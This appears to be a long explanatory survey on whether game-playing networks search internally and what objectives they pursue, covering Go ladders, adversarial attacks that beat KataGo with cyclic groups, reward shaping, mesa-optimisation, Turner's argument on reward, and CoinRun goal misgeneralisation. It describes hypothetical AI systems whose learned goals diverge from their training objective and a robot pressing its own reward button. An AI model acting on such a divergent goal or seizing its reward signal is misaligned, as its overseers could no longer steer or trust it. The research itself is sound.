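In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture enemy stones by filling all the empty points next to them. A *ladder* is a chase in which each of the attacker's moves threatens to capture and the defender has only one way to escape. The stones form a staircase across the board, and when the staircase reaches the edge, the defender loses all their stones in it. But the defender escapes if another of their stones, called a *ladder breaker*, already stands in the path. A player can judge a ladder by following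 the forced moves one at a time, or just by looking along the diagonal for a breaker.

Du (2023), in *Inside the Mind of a Superhuman Go Model*, studied how Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, handles ladders without search. Du created 50 pairs of boards, each with one board that had a ladder breaker and one that didn't. The network gave the move that continues the ladder an average probability of 39.7% when there was no breaker and 3.4% when there was one.

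Most of this difference passes through a single channel. When Du copied the activations of channel 118 in the first five layers from the board with a breaker into the run without one, this alone produced 79.9% of the fall in log probability. Information can travel only two points per layer in this network, and the judgement formed about as soon as information about the breaker could arrive.

However, the channel does not detect ladders. When Du moved one stone so that the ladder no longer existed, the channel's activations hardly changed, although the network's choice of move changed completely. The channel seems to signal a stone further along the diagonal, and later layers presumably combine this with evidence that a ladder has started. The network also has separate channels for the four directions in which a ladder can run, although the directions are equivalent under the rules.

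Du also noticed that the network judged ladders much less accurately when they had already run unusually far. Such a ladder has fewer moves left before the edge, so it should be easier for a procedure that follows the moves one by one. Du attributes the lower accuracy to the rarity of long ladders in the training games, since players almost never play a ladder out. This is what one would expect if the network relies on patterns, but Du mentions it only as a side observation and gives no figures.

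### Cyclic groups

Programs that use a search can also fail badly on unfamiliar positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent by rewarding it for beating a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponent learned to draw KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones, which it then captured. The opponent otherwise played so badly that human amateurs could beat it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and this estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

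KataGo's developer suggested an explanation in a comment on Du's post. A group of stones is safe if it surrounds two separate empty spaces, called *eyes*, because the opponent can't fill both at once. The network may count eyes by passing partial counts from stone to stone. If the stones form a ring, a count can travel around it and be added again, so the network treats a group with too few eyes as safe. In ordinary games a group with two or more eyes almost never dies, which would explain why the network is so confident.

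The opponent's win rate fell only slowly as KataGo searched more. The opponent won 97% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, already enough for superhuman play. It won 82% at one million simulations per move and 72% at ten million, which take more than an hour on good home hardware.

Search helped much more in the forgotten chess puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues collected, because the value output was correct after a single move. With a cyclic group, the value output can stay wrong until just before the capture. The search must then follow the right line almost to its end before it finds any sign of trouble, and until then the network's evaluations steer it towards other lines.

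In December 2022, KataGo's training began to include a small share of games that start from cyclic positions, and the retrained network soon beat the original opponent in nearly every game. But when Wang and colleagues trained the opponent further, it started winning again with a variation of the same strategy.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. One alternated between training the opponent and training KataGo for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points, with a transformer, in case the convolutions caused the problem. The table shows how often an opponent trained against each version won. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute behind the work.

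| Program | Simulations per move | Opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before retraining | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo before retraining | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

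The opponents had different amounts of training, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences, but they show that every defence left the weakness in place. Retraining made new attacks take more compute, and it sometimes made search more effective. Another opponent, trained separately against the program from the nine rounds, won 81% of its games when the program used 512 simulations per move but only 4% when it used 4,096.

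The transformer's results indicate that convolutions are not the cause, or at least not the only one. Tseng and colleagues suspect training by self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that play and evaluate positions as it does. Most of the attacks that reliably beat the defended programs are variations on the cyclic one. Humans see little difference between these variations and find them about equally easy to defend against. The networks learned to handle the variations in their training data without learning what the variations have in common. A different kind of attack, on the December 2023 version, led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. It won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 simulations per move, but it held up less well against longer searches than the cyclic attacks did. These experiments ended in 2024, so they don't show how well newer versions would do.

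### Failures with a working search

KataGo's search is ordinary program code, so we know that it generates and compares lines of play. Yet KataGo still loses positions that a novice could learn to defend. So when a network without an external search fails on unusual positions, it may still be searching internally. The failure shows only that something the network learned, such as how to evaluate positions or which moves to consider, doesn't extend to those positions.

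A test is more informative when calculation and familiarity predict different results, as they do for long ladders. The critic of the look-ahead results proposed such a test for chess. Researchers would train a network both to choose moves and to predict whether a position contains a forced mate. They would leave one type of mate out of the training data for prediction but keep it in the data for choosing moves. A network that looks ahead could still predict these mates by following the moves it has learned to play and recognising the final position, whereas one that relies on patterns would have nothing to connect these positions with a forced mate.

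Jenner doubted that leaving out a narrow type of mate would work as a test, because the network might predict the missing mates correctly anyway if the two outputs share most of their computation. Jenner was much less sure that the network would do so for a broad category, such as all back-rank mates, so leaving out a broad category would be a better test.

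## Theory: what a policy or value function reveals about the objective

In a program with an explicit search, the objective is a separate part of the code. The search generates positions, and a few lines that implement the rules determine who has won. A programmer can read those lines, or replace them to give the program a different objective. A network that learned from the search has no such lines. Its outputs depend on the objective, but it isn't obvious whether anyone could recover the objective from them or change it.

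A two-state problem is enough to show the difficulty. In state $s$, an agent can take a reward of 1 and stop, or wait. Waiting gives no reward and leads to state $s'$, where the agent takes a reward of 2 and stops. A discount $\gamma$ of 0.9 reduces a reward by 10% for each step of delay, so waiting is worth $0.9\times 2=1.8$, and the best policy is to wait.

### Changing the prize

If the later prize is cut from 2 to 1, a search that uses the current rewards compares 1 for taking at once with $0.9\times 1=0.9$ for waiting, and switches to taking. A stored policy still waits. Stored action values lead to the same mistake, because they are still 1 for taking and 1.8 for waiting.

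More training would correct this. The agent would wait, receive 1 instead of 2, and lower its value for $s'$ and then for waiting. The opposite change is harder to learn. If the later prize had been 1 during training and then rose to 2, the agent would keep taking the early prize and, unless it explored, would never discover the increase.

AlphaZero's search is only partly replaceable in this sense, because it stops at positions that the network evaluates. A search that stopped at $s'$ and used the stored value of 2 would still wait. Reversing the sign of the stored values doesn't generally work either, even when the new objective is the exact opposite of the old one. Suppose the earlier counter game is changed so that whoever takes the last counter loses. With two counters left, the old value is +1, because the player to move takes both. Reversing the sign gives −1, but the correct value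 is still +1, because the player now takes one counter and leaves the last to the opponent. The old values are for play in which both players try to take the last counter, and reversing the sign doesn't correct for the change in their moves. A search that follows every line to the end of the game needs only the new rule. Retargeting a search that a network had learned internally would be limited in the same way as retargeting AlphaZero's if that search relied on learned evaluations.

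### Reward shaping

Someone who can't replace the objective in a policy might still hope to read it there. An old technique for speeding up training, *reward shaping*, shows why that often fails. Shaping adds rewards that guide the learner towards good behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to do this without changing the best policy. Every state $s$ gets a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and the new reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ is

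$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Shaping bonuses that are not based on potentials can change which policy is optimal. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a bicycle ride in which each step has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If each step towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward and a step back together earn $2-1=1$, so riding in circles forever earns more than reaching the goal. A bicycle-riding program from 1998 circled its starting point because its designers rewarded progress towards the goal but did not penalise riding away from it. Potential-based bonuses prevent this because a step back loses the bonus that the step forward earned.

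Ng and colleagues also proved that no other added reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy without further assumptions about the problem. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Evan Porteus with a similar result in 1975.

In the two-state problem, give $s$ a potential of 1 and everything else a potential of 0:

| | Original rewards | Shaped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for taking in $s$ | 1 | 0 |
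| Reward for waiting in $s$ | 0 | −1 |
| Later prize | 2 | 2 |
| Action value of taking | 1 | 0 |
| Action value of waiting | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Best policy | wait | wait |

The value of $s$ falls from 1.8 to 0.8, but the best policy stays the same, so the policy doesn't reveal which rewards the agent trained on. Adding randomness through a softmax over the action values doesn't help, because the agent waits with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.8})$, or 0.69, in both cases. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that, in general, such a policy depends only on the differences between action values. AlphaZero's policy target doesn't reveal which rewards the agent trained on either.

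Shaping can also remove all information from the state values. Klassen points out that if every state's potential equals its optimal value, the new optimal values are all zero. In this example, the potentials are 1.8 for $s$ and 2 for $s'$, so the reward becomes −0.8 for taking now, 0 for waiting and 0 for the later prize. The agent still waits, even though every state value is zero.

Even watching an agent learn may not reveal which rewards it was trained on. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaped rewards makes the same updates as a learner that receives the ordinary rewards but starts with the potentials added to its action values. For a broad class of policies, the two learners also behave identically throughout training.

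### Reading rewards from action values

Exact optimal action values do distinguish the original rewards from the shaped ones, as long as the observer knows the dynamics, meaning which state follows each action. An action value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next, so subtraction recovers the reward:

$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

For the original rewards, taking gives $1-0=1$ and waiting gives $1.8-0.9\times 2=0$. For the shaped rewards, taking gives $0-0=0$ and waiting gives $0.8-0.9\times 2=-1$. Given these rewards, an outside program could change the later prize to 1 and plan again, but the stored numbers alone include no procedure for doing this.

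State values alone reveal less about the reward than action values do. The optimal value of $s$ is 1.8 because the agent waits, so the subtraction gives the reward for waiting. We can infer only that the reward for taking is at most 1.8.

### Which rewards fit the same behaviour

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much each kind of information leaves open, even with unlimited data. Let $x$ be the reward for taking, $y$ the reward for waiting and $z$ the later prize. Their results then look like this:

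| What the observer knows | What stays open in general | What it fixes in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action values | How a reward is spread over the possible next states | $x=1$, $y=0$, $z=2$ |
| A softmax policy with a known amount of randomness | The same, plus potential shaping | $y+0.9z-x=0.8$ |
| An optimal policy | Every change that keeps exactly the same actions optimal | $y+0.9z-x>0$ |

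*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the shaping result for random policies of this kind to continuous states and actions.

An optimal policy reveals very little about the reward. If taking the early prize gives a reward of 1 and waiting gives nothing immediately, a policy of waiting is optimal for any later prize above 1.11. All these rewards lead to the same behaviour in the same environment, so the ambiguity is harmless for predicting the agent there, but it matters when the environment changes. Suppose that waiting now reaches the later prize only half the time. With a prize of 2, waiting is worth 0.9 and the agent should take the early prize. With a prize of 100, which fits the old policy equally well, waiting is worth 45 and the agent should still wait. Potential shaping does not cause this problem, because it preserves the optimal policy under any dynamics.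 The two columns of rewards in the earlier table therefore differ more in how they account for reward than in the agent's goal.

Even exact action values can mislead when the dynamics change. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. Rewarding the first state with 10 and the second with −10 gives the same action values as rewarding both with 0. If the probability of reaching the first state rises to 60%, the expected reward becomes 2 in the first case and stays at 0 in the second. Larger amounts than 10 and −10 could make this gap any size. Skalse and colleagues prove that the recovered reward can take any value for every action whose dynamics have changed, provided that rewards can vary with the next state.

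Observing the agent in several environments narrows the set of rewards it could be optimising. In the two-state problem, a researcher could lower the chance that waiting reaches the later prize. If the agent switches to taking the early prize when this chance falls below 56%, and waiting gives no reward, the later prize must be worth twice the early one. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that sufficiently different dynamics guarantee that a learned reward transfers to new environments, even if it differs from the original.

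Assumptions about the form of the reward also help identify it. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), a reward that depends only on the state is determined up to a constant if shaping it with any non-constant potential would make it depend on the action too. An observer of chess who assumes that only the final result is rewarded similarly rules out nearly all shaping, but that assumption comes from knowledge of the game, not from the moves.

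Inferring the reward from a policy is harder in a two-player game. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds that one fixed pair of policies may not determine the exact reward, and aims instead for a reward that produces approximately the same best responses. Its error bound for exact recovery grows as the probability of the least likely action falls. A strong chess policy gives many legal moves almost no probability, so a good estimate would require an enormous number of observed games.

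### Goals and errors of planning

All of this assumes that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe an agent as a pair $(p,R)$, where $R$ is a reward function and the *planner* $p$ maps any reward function to a policy. The observer sees only the policy $\pi$ and knows that $p(R)=\pi$.

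Let the prizes in the example be one coin now and two coins later. At least four pairs fit an agent that waits:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Maximises the total | +1 per coin |
| Minimises the total | −1 per coin |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | +1 for waiting |
| Waits, whatever the reward is | 0 for everything |

Any reward function can fit any policy, because a planner may ignore its reward. If an observer reduces the later prize to one coin and the agent switches to taking, the last two explanations fail as they stand. But the observer can repair them by adding either that taking earns the reward when the later prize is one coin or that the planner takes in that case, and can make similar repairs after every further test. The pair with two minus signs needs no repair because it always predicts the same actions as the first pair. Testing the agent in more environments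 therefore doesn't resolve this ambiguity, although it does narrow down the reward when the planner is known.

The usual remedy would be to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a pair. Any pair that fits can generate the policy with a little extra code, so no pair is much simpler than the policy. Given the policy, the last two pairs in the table also take only a little code, so they are among the simplest. Reversing both signs adds almost no code, so a goal and its opposite are about equally simple. These results assume a programming language in which such operations are short, as they are in ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proof, that a sensible account of a person's goals and biases is much more complex than the simplest pair that fits.

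That last argument is about humans and doesn't apply to every program. For AlphaZero with its search, the true pair is fairly simple, since it consists of the search, the network and the rule for winning. But the empty explanations are about as simple, so simplicity still wouldn't identify the true one, though reading the code does.

The forgotten chess puzzles raise the same problem for a network. When Leela's network plays a safe move instead of a winning sacrifice, it might be choosing moves for their chances of winning and misjudging the sacrifice, or it might be giving safety some weight of its own. The moves are consistent with both explanations. Steering the activations and rerunning the training search provided evidence beyond the moves themselves. The theorem assumes an observer who has only the policy, so it doesn't apply to this evidence.

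People constantly infer each other's goals and often agree on them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions, and an observer who gets them wrong infers the wrong goal. Suppose the agent in the example chooses by a softmax with action values multiplied by 2, so that it waits 83% of the time. An observer who knows that taking gives a reward of 1, but assumes a multiplier of 1, would infer a later prize of 2.89 instead of 2. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications, so it is important to know how large the resulting errors in the inferred goal can get.

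The agent's beliefs are also unknown. An agent that keeps waiting after the prize falls may like waiting, or it may not have noticed the change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much uncertainty about an agent's model of the world remains after observing its behaviour, and which actions that uncertainty leaves possible in new situations.

### Successor features

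A value function can keep the objective separate if its designers build it that way. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a reward that is a weighted sum of *features* of each step, $r=\boldsymbol\phi^\top\mathbf{w}$. The features describe what happens and the weights give its worth. Instead of future reward, the agent learns the discounted total of each feature that it should expect under a policy $\pi$. These totals are the *successor features* $\boldsymbol\psi^\pi$, and they give the action value for any weights:

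$$\boldsymbol\psi^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\boldsymbol\phi_t \,\Big|\, s,a\Big], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a)=\boldsymbol\psi^\pi(s,a)^\top\mathbf{w}$$

In the two-state problem, let one feature count early prizes and the other count late ones. The successor features are (1, 0) for taking and (0, 0.9) for waiting. With weights of (1, 2), the action values are 1 and 1.8, so the agent waits. When the late prize is cut from 2 to 1, the weights become (1, 1) and the action values become 1 and 0.9. The agent then switches to taking without a search or any new training in the environment.

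The agent can't always adapt so well, because successor features depend on the policy they were learned from. Suppose state $s'$ offers a red prize and a blue one, and the stored policy always takes red. The reward then changes so that red is worth 0 and blue 3. The successor features for waiting contain 0.9 red prizes and no blue ones, so waiting appears worthless and the agent takes the early prize of 1. A search would find the best plan, which is to wait and take blue for 2.7.

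Storing several policies reduces this problem. If the agent also has successor features for a policy that prefers blue, it finds the 2.7 and waits. Barreto and colleagues call this *generalised policy improvement*. The agent evaluates every action under every stored policy $\pi_i$ with the new weights and picks the action with the highest value found. If no stored action value is wrong by more than $\epsilon$, the resulting policy $\pi$ satisfies

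$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)\;\ge\;\max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)-\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With exact values, the new policy does at least as well as every stored one. With a discount of 0.9, value errors of up to $\epsilon$ weaken this guarantee by $20\epsilon$, so errors of 0.05 could reduce the return by as much as the whole early prize. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) notes that the guarantee doesn't depend on successor features. Successor features make it practical by giving the values of old policies under new weights with little computation.

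In a test by Barreto and colleagues, an agent collected objects in a building with four rooms while the rewards for three classes of object changed 250 times. With successor features, the agent earned more than twice the average return of an earlier method that also reused old policies. The team also trained a simulated robot arm to reach 4 of 12 targets, and its performance improved on the other 8. However, the features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had already built in what might matter later. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the guarantees to tasks that the features don't fully describe.

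Some chess networks contain a small version of this. Leela's value output predicts the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately, and these are the expected values of three features of the final result. Suppose one move gives a 50% chance of a win, 10% of a draw and 40% of a loss, and another gives 20%, 65% and 15%. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the first move is slightly better, with 0.10 against 0.05. A player who needs only a draw to win a match can instead add the chances of a win and a draw, which gives 60% for the first move and 85% for the second. The player couldn't calculate these totals from a network that stored only 0.10 and 0.05. The predicted chances still describe players who value a win above a draw, so they probably understate how often a player who wanted only a draw would get one.

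### A real value output

The subtraction that recovers rewards needs exact values, but a trained network only estimates them. If each estimate is wrong by up to $\epsilon$, the recovered reward in the example can be wrong by as much as $1.9\epsilon$. In chess, no move before the end of the game carries a reward, so any reward the subtraction finds there is an error. In the forgotten puzzles, the average winning chance rose by 54 percentage points after the correct move, so the subtraction would wrongly assign that move an average penalty of the same size.

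The calculation also assumes that the observer knows whose play the values describe. AlphaZero's value output describes players that search, so combining it with moves chosen by the network alone would give the wrong rewards. The estimates for successive positions also need not agree, because training compares each one with the result of a game, not with the next estimate. Where training included few or no examples, as with KataGo's cyclic groups, the values may have little to do with the objective.

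Some of the assumptions hold in board games, where the dynamics are known exactly and the whole state is visible. Neither is usually true for a robot or a program that writes text, and an observer would have to estimate the dynamics along with the reward.

Even a perfect value output would show only what it had learned to predict. Neither the Sokoban network nor Leela's network without search uses its value output to choose moves, so a reward recovered from that output need not be what the policy pursues, if the policy pursues anything.

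## Arguments and experiments on whether a trained network pursues a goal

Saying that a network "optimises for winning" can mean several things, and people often move from one meaning to another without noticing. It may mean that training adjusted the parameters so that the network wins more often. It may mean that the network behaves as if it were trying to win. Or it may mean that the network represents winning internally and picks moves because they lead to it.

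In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues distinguish three objectives. The base objective is the one used in training, and the learned objective is the one the trained system itself pursues. The *behavioural objective* is the goal an observer would infer from what the system does, using a perfect method of inference. For example, a designer optimised a bottle cap to keep water in the bottle, and an observer could describe its behaviour that way, but the cap doesn't choose anything.

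### Why training might produce a search

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an *optimiser* if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. If training happens to produce an optimiser, they call it a *mesa-optimiser*. AlphaZero's search doesn't count as one because programmers wrote it.

They give two main reasons why training might favour a mesa-optimiser. One is that a search can adapt to situations that training never covered. They illustrate this with a simple model. Let $P$ be the total optimisation that training can do, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. The environment has $N$ situations, each of which needs completely different behaviour. The network itself contributes $x$ bits by searching at the time of the decision, and training must spend $f(x)$ bits to make it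 capable of that. Each situation then receives

$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

bits of optimisation. What training builds in directly has to be divided among all the situations, but the network can use its whole search on the one in front of it. Suppose that $P=100$ and $f(x)=x^2$:

| Situations | Best amount of search, $x$ | Bits per situation with that search | Bits per situation without search |
|---|---|---|---|
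| 1 | 0.5 | 100.25 | 100 |
| 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

With one situation, search hardly matters. With a hundred, the best choice is to spend all of training on the ability to search.

The model depends heavily on the assumption that situations have nothing in common. In chess, one learned pattern can help in thousands of positions, so training has to divide its effort among far fewer cases than there are positions. Hubinger and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with many questionable simplifications.

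Their other reason is compression. A general method for finding paths is shorter than a list of every turn in a long maze, and it works in any maze. If training favors simple solutions, a network trained on only one maze may still learn the general method.

Other features of training make a network less likely to learn a search. A limit on running time favours answers worked out in advance, and Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimiser. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it may never reach a search if a partial one is useless. A search written by programmers reduces the need for one inside the network. Memory that carries over between steps, however, makes a search easier to learn.

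These considerations fit the networks described so far fairly well. The Sokoban network, which has memory and had no search to rely on, shows the clearest internal planning. Leela's network has no memory and did have a search to rely on, and the evidence there supports look-ahead but not a full search. But two networks are too few to establish the theory, especially since they also differ in their game and design.

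Hubinger and colleagues also considered it plausible that a simple network, if it could learn to play chess well from reward alone, would have to learn something like a tree search. This claim is easier to examine now than it was in 2019, because chess networks can play at master level without an external search. But the strongest of them learned from the results of searches or from Stockfish's evaluations. This training gave them answers that a network learning only from reward would have had to discover, so they don't quite test the claim.

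### Why the learned objective might differ

Even if training does produce a search, it selects the network by its outputs. If $O_{\text{base}}$ is the training objective and $O_{\text{mesa}}$ the learned one, Hubinger and colleagues describe the result as

$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big],\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi\,\mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)\big]$$

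Training changes the parameters $\theta$ to improve the policy $\pi_\theta$, without directly comparing the training objective with any objective the network has learned. A learned objective that differs from the training objective can therefore persist if it leads to good behaviour in training.

Suppose a button always turns on a lamp after ten seconds, and nothing else turns it on. Training rewards the network when the lamp is on. A network that pursues button presses and one that pursues light will both press the button as often as they can, so training doesn't favour either. The timing of the reward shows that it comes from the lamp, but if training selects only for behaviour, this doesn't lead it to favour one network over the other.

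A substitute goal can save computation, because a network that aims directly at pressing the button doesn't need to work out at every decision that the button leads to light. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect a limit on running time to make a learned search less likely, but to make a substitute goal more likely if a search develops anyway.

They call the whole argument speculative. They also point out that nobody has a general and precise definition of an optimiser, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent goal.

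### Does amortised training lead to direct optimisation?

A more sceptical argument starts from the fact that most machine learning is amortised optimisation. On this view, a network in a new situation generalises from behaviour that worked in training, rather than looking for the action that scores highest on an objective.

A direct optimiser with more time can find plans unlike anything it has done before, so the risk it poses depends almost entirely on its objective. An amortised system should stay closer to its training data and improve more gradually with more data and computation. If trained networks are amortised, the main risk would be bad generalisation, and developers would have to choose the training data as carefully as the reward. Supporters of this view also doubt that a fixed forward pass, with no loops or branching, leaves much room for a powerful search.

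The most direct objection to the last point is that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimiser needs. The idea that it needs loops comes from textbook search algorithms, and a large feed-forward network can compute many functions. The Sokoban network has loops, but its search looks quite unlike those algorithms. A language model also gets around the limit on a single forward pass by writing out intermediate steps, as the models trained on search traces do.

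Critics also say that the distinction restates the earlier question. Hubinger and colleagues already distinguished training, which selects a network, from a search that the selected network might carry out. In the newer terms, they asked whether amortised training produces a direct optimiser, and calling the training amortised doesn't answer that. The newer terms are still useful because they provide a name for the alternative, a network that behaves competently without searching.

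Whether amortised systems are safer depends on what they learn from. A *reward model* is a network trained to predict how people would rate an answer. A program can generate a hundred answers and return the one that the reward model scores highest, which is direct optimisation. Developers can also amortise this selection by training a language model on the highest-scoring answers. If the reward model scores confident mistakes too highly, the language model will learn to make them. So an amortised system that stays close to its training data will still behave badly if a search put bad solutions in that data.

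Results from board games also complicate the contrast between amortised systems and those that search. The searchless chess network that Mészáros and colleagues trained lost strength in unfamiliar positions, as expected of an amortised system, but KataGo, which uses search to play Go, also fails in some unfamiliar positions. When a system combines search with learned evaluations, both affect how well it generalises.

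### Reward as an update to the network

Researchers often say that reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise reward. Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that this confuses what training does with what the trained network wants. In the simplest method of the kind he discusses, the network takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $R$, and training changes the parameters by

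$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)$$

The gradient is the direction that makes the action more probable. The reward scales the step in that direction, and a negative reward reverses it. Doubling the reward has the same effect on this step as doubling the learning rate $\eta$. The reward isn't an input to the network, which may have no way of detecting it.

Suppose developers train a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that produced this behaviour, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later learns how the button works, it could press the button itself. Turner argues that it would have no reason to, because training never strengthened any computation for pressing the button. It might even avoid the button, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of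 collecting rubbish.

Turner answers the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies reward. If a maze gives a reward only at the exit, and the exit is the only red object, training favours reaching the exit and reaching red objects as much as getting reward. He also points to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes without making this their main goal.

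Turner's thesis is narrower than the title suggests. He calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both. This definition is behavioural, so the agent doesn't need to search or represent reward to meet it. Turner accepts that trained networks can have goals, and he expects the robot to care about rubbish. *Two notions of a goal*, which discusses his claim, makes a related distinction between target states and success metrics. If training stops before an agent is deployed, the agent still chooses actions, but the metric no longer changes it.

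### Reward when a search is part of the system

Turner limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, like the update above. An agent that searches for the actions with the highest reward does optimise reward, as he accepts for AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computation. He doesn't expect the same of a tree search that relies on a neural network's evaluations. He suggests that whether an agent optimises reward probably depends on how much of its computation is search at the time of the decision.

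AlphaZero is the test case in this dispute, which has continued on the forums where Turner published the essay. His critics argue that the network is only a store of earlier search results. They say a long enough search would remove the errors in the network's evaluations, because it would reach the end of every line of play, where the rules give the true result. On this view, the whole system optimises reward, however imperfectly. Turner replies that the search mostly optimises the learned evaluation, which might favour something that only correlated with winning in the training games.

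A small calculation shows how both can be right. Suppose that move A is worth 0.2 and move B is worth 0. The network evaluates the positions after A correctly but values those after B at 0.5. If a fraction $t$ of the simulations reaches the end of the game and the rest stop at the network's evaluation, B gets an average of $0.5(1-t)$. The search therefore follows the learned evaluation and prefers B until more than 60% of the simulations reach the end, when the results determined by the rules outweigh the network's error. In the middle of a chess game, almost no simulations reach the end, so the guarantee about long searches has little practical effect.

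For chess, part of the dispute is also about words. Turner's test is what an agent does when getting the reward and succeeding require different actions, but in AlphaZero's games a player gets +1 only by winning. AlphaZero's very effective search for wins is therefore not evidence of whether it would prefer the reward to the win.

### Networks that track reward without a built-in search

Even training without a search can produce a network whose choices follow reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum discussion, includes an example with two levers, of which only the left one pays at first. A feed-forward network with no input learns to pull the left lever. If training stops and the payments are then swapped, it keeps pulling the left lever forever. A recurrent network that receives its past rewards as input can switch to the right lever after a few failures, although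 its parameters haven't changed.

Such a network may have learned to estimate which lever pays more often. If the good lever pays 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, a failure is four times as likely when the levers have been swapped. If the odds of a swap start at 1 to 500, they reach about 1 to 2 after four failures and 2 to 1 after five, so the best policy is to switch after the fifth.

This example shows that model-free training can produce a network that pursues reward, but not that it usually does. The same discussion also gives a reason for caution about what the network contains. Once a network has solved this problem, a simple rule that counts recent rewards can replace it using a tiny fraction of the computation. A network that has learned this rule would pull the same levers as one that keeps a running estimate, so its choices alone wouldn't show which method it uses.

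### Replacing the target of a learned search

John Wentworth's post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment: Just Retarget the Search* proposed that if a trained network contains a search, developers might be able to use it. With good enough tools for reading the network, they would find the search, identify its target and replace that target with another. Wentworth offered this as a simpler alternative to training schemes that also require such tools.

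The network would need a search that works for many different targets, with the target stored separately in a form that developers could recognise and overwrite. It would also need an internal representation of what the developers want, which they could use as the new target. The rest of the network would have to keep working with that new target.

The last condition is doubtful even for programs whose code we can read, because evaluations made for one objective can mislead a search for another, as in the counter game with the reversed rule. If someone wanted Stockfish to keep as many pawns as possible, the evaluation function and endgame tables that make its search efficient would be useless or misleading. A learned search would have had only one target throughout training, so gradient descent would be likely to build similar shortcuts into it.

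It is also unclear how much the search contributes. A network that can perform $10^{15}$ operations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans, but it might compare ten or a million that learned heuristics have suggested. If those heuristics only suggest plans for the old target, a search given a new target would have to choose the least bad of them. Supporters reply that a general search could generate its own heuristics for each new problem, for instance by breaking it into smaller ones, but no one has found a search like that inside a trained network.

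### CoinRun

Experiments can separate a training objective from a behavioural objective by changing the environment after training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues did this with CoinRun, a simple video game, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles on the way to a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The levels differed in other ways, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves.

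For the test, Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but appears to use them for a different goal. The reward was correct throughout, so the cause was not a badly chosen training objective.

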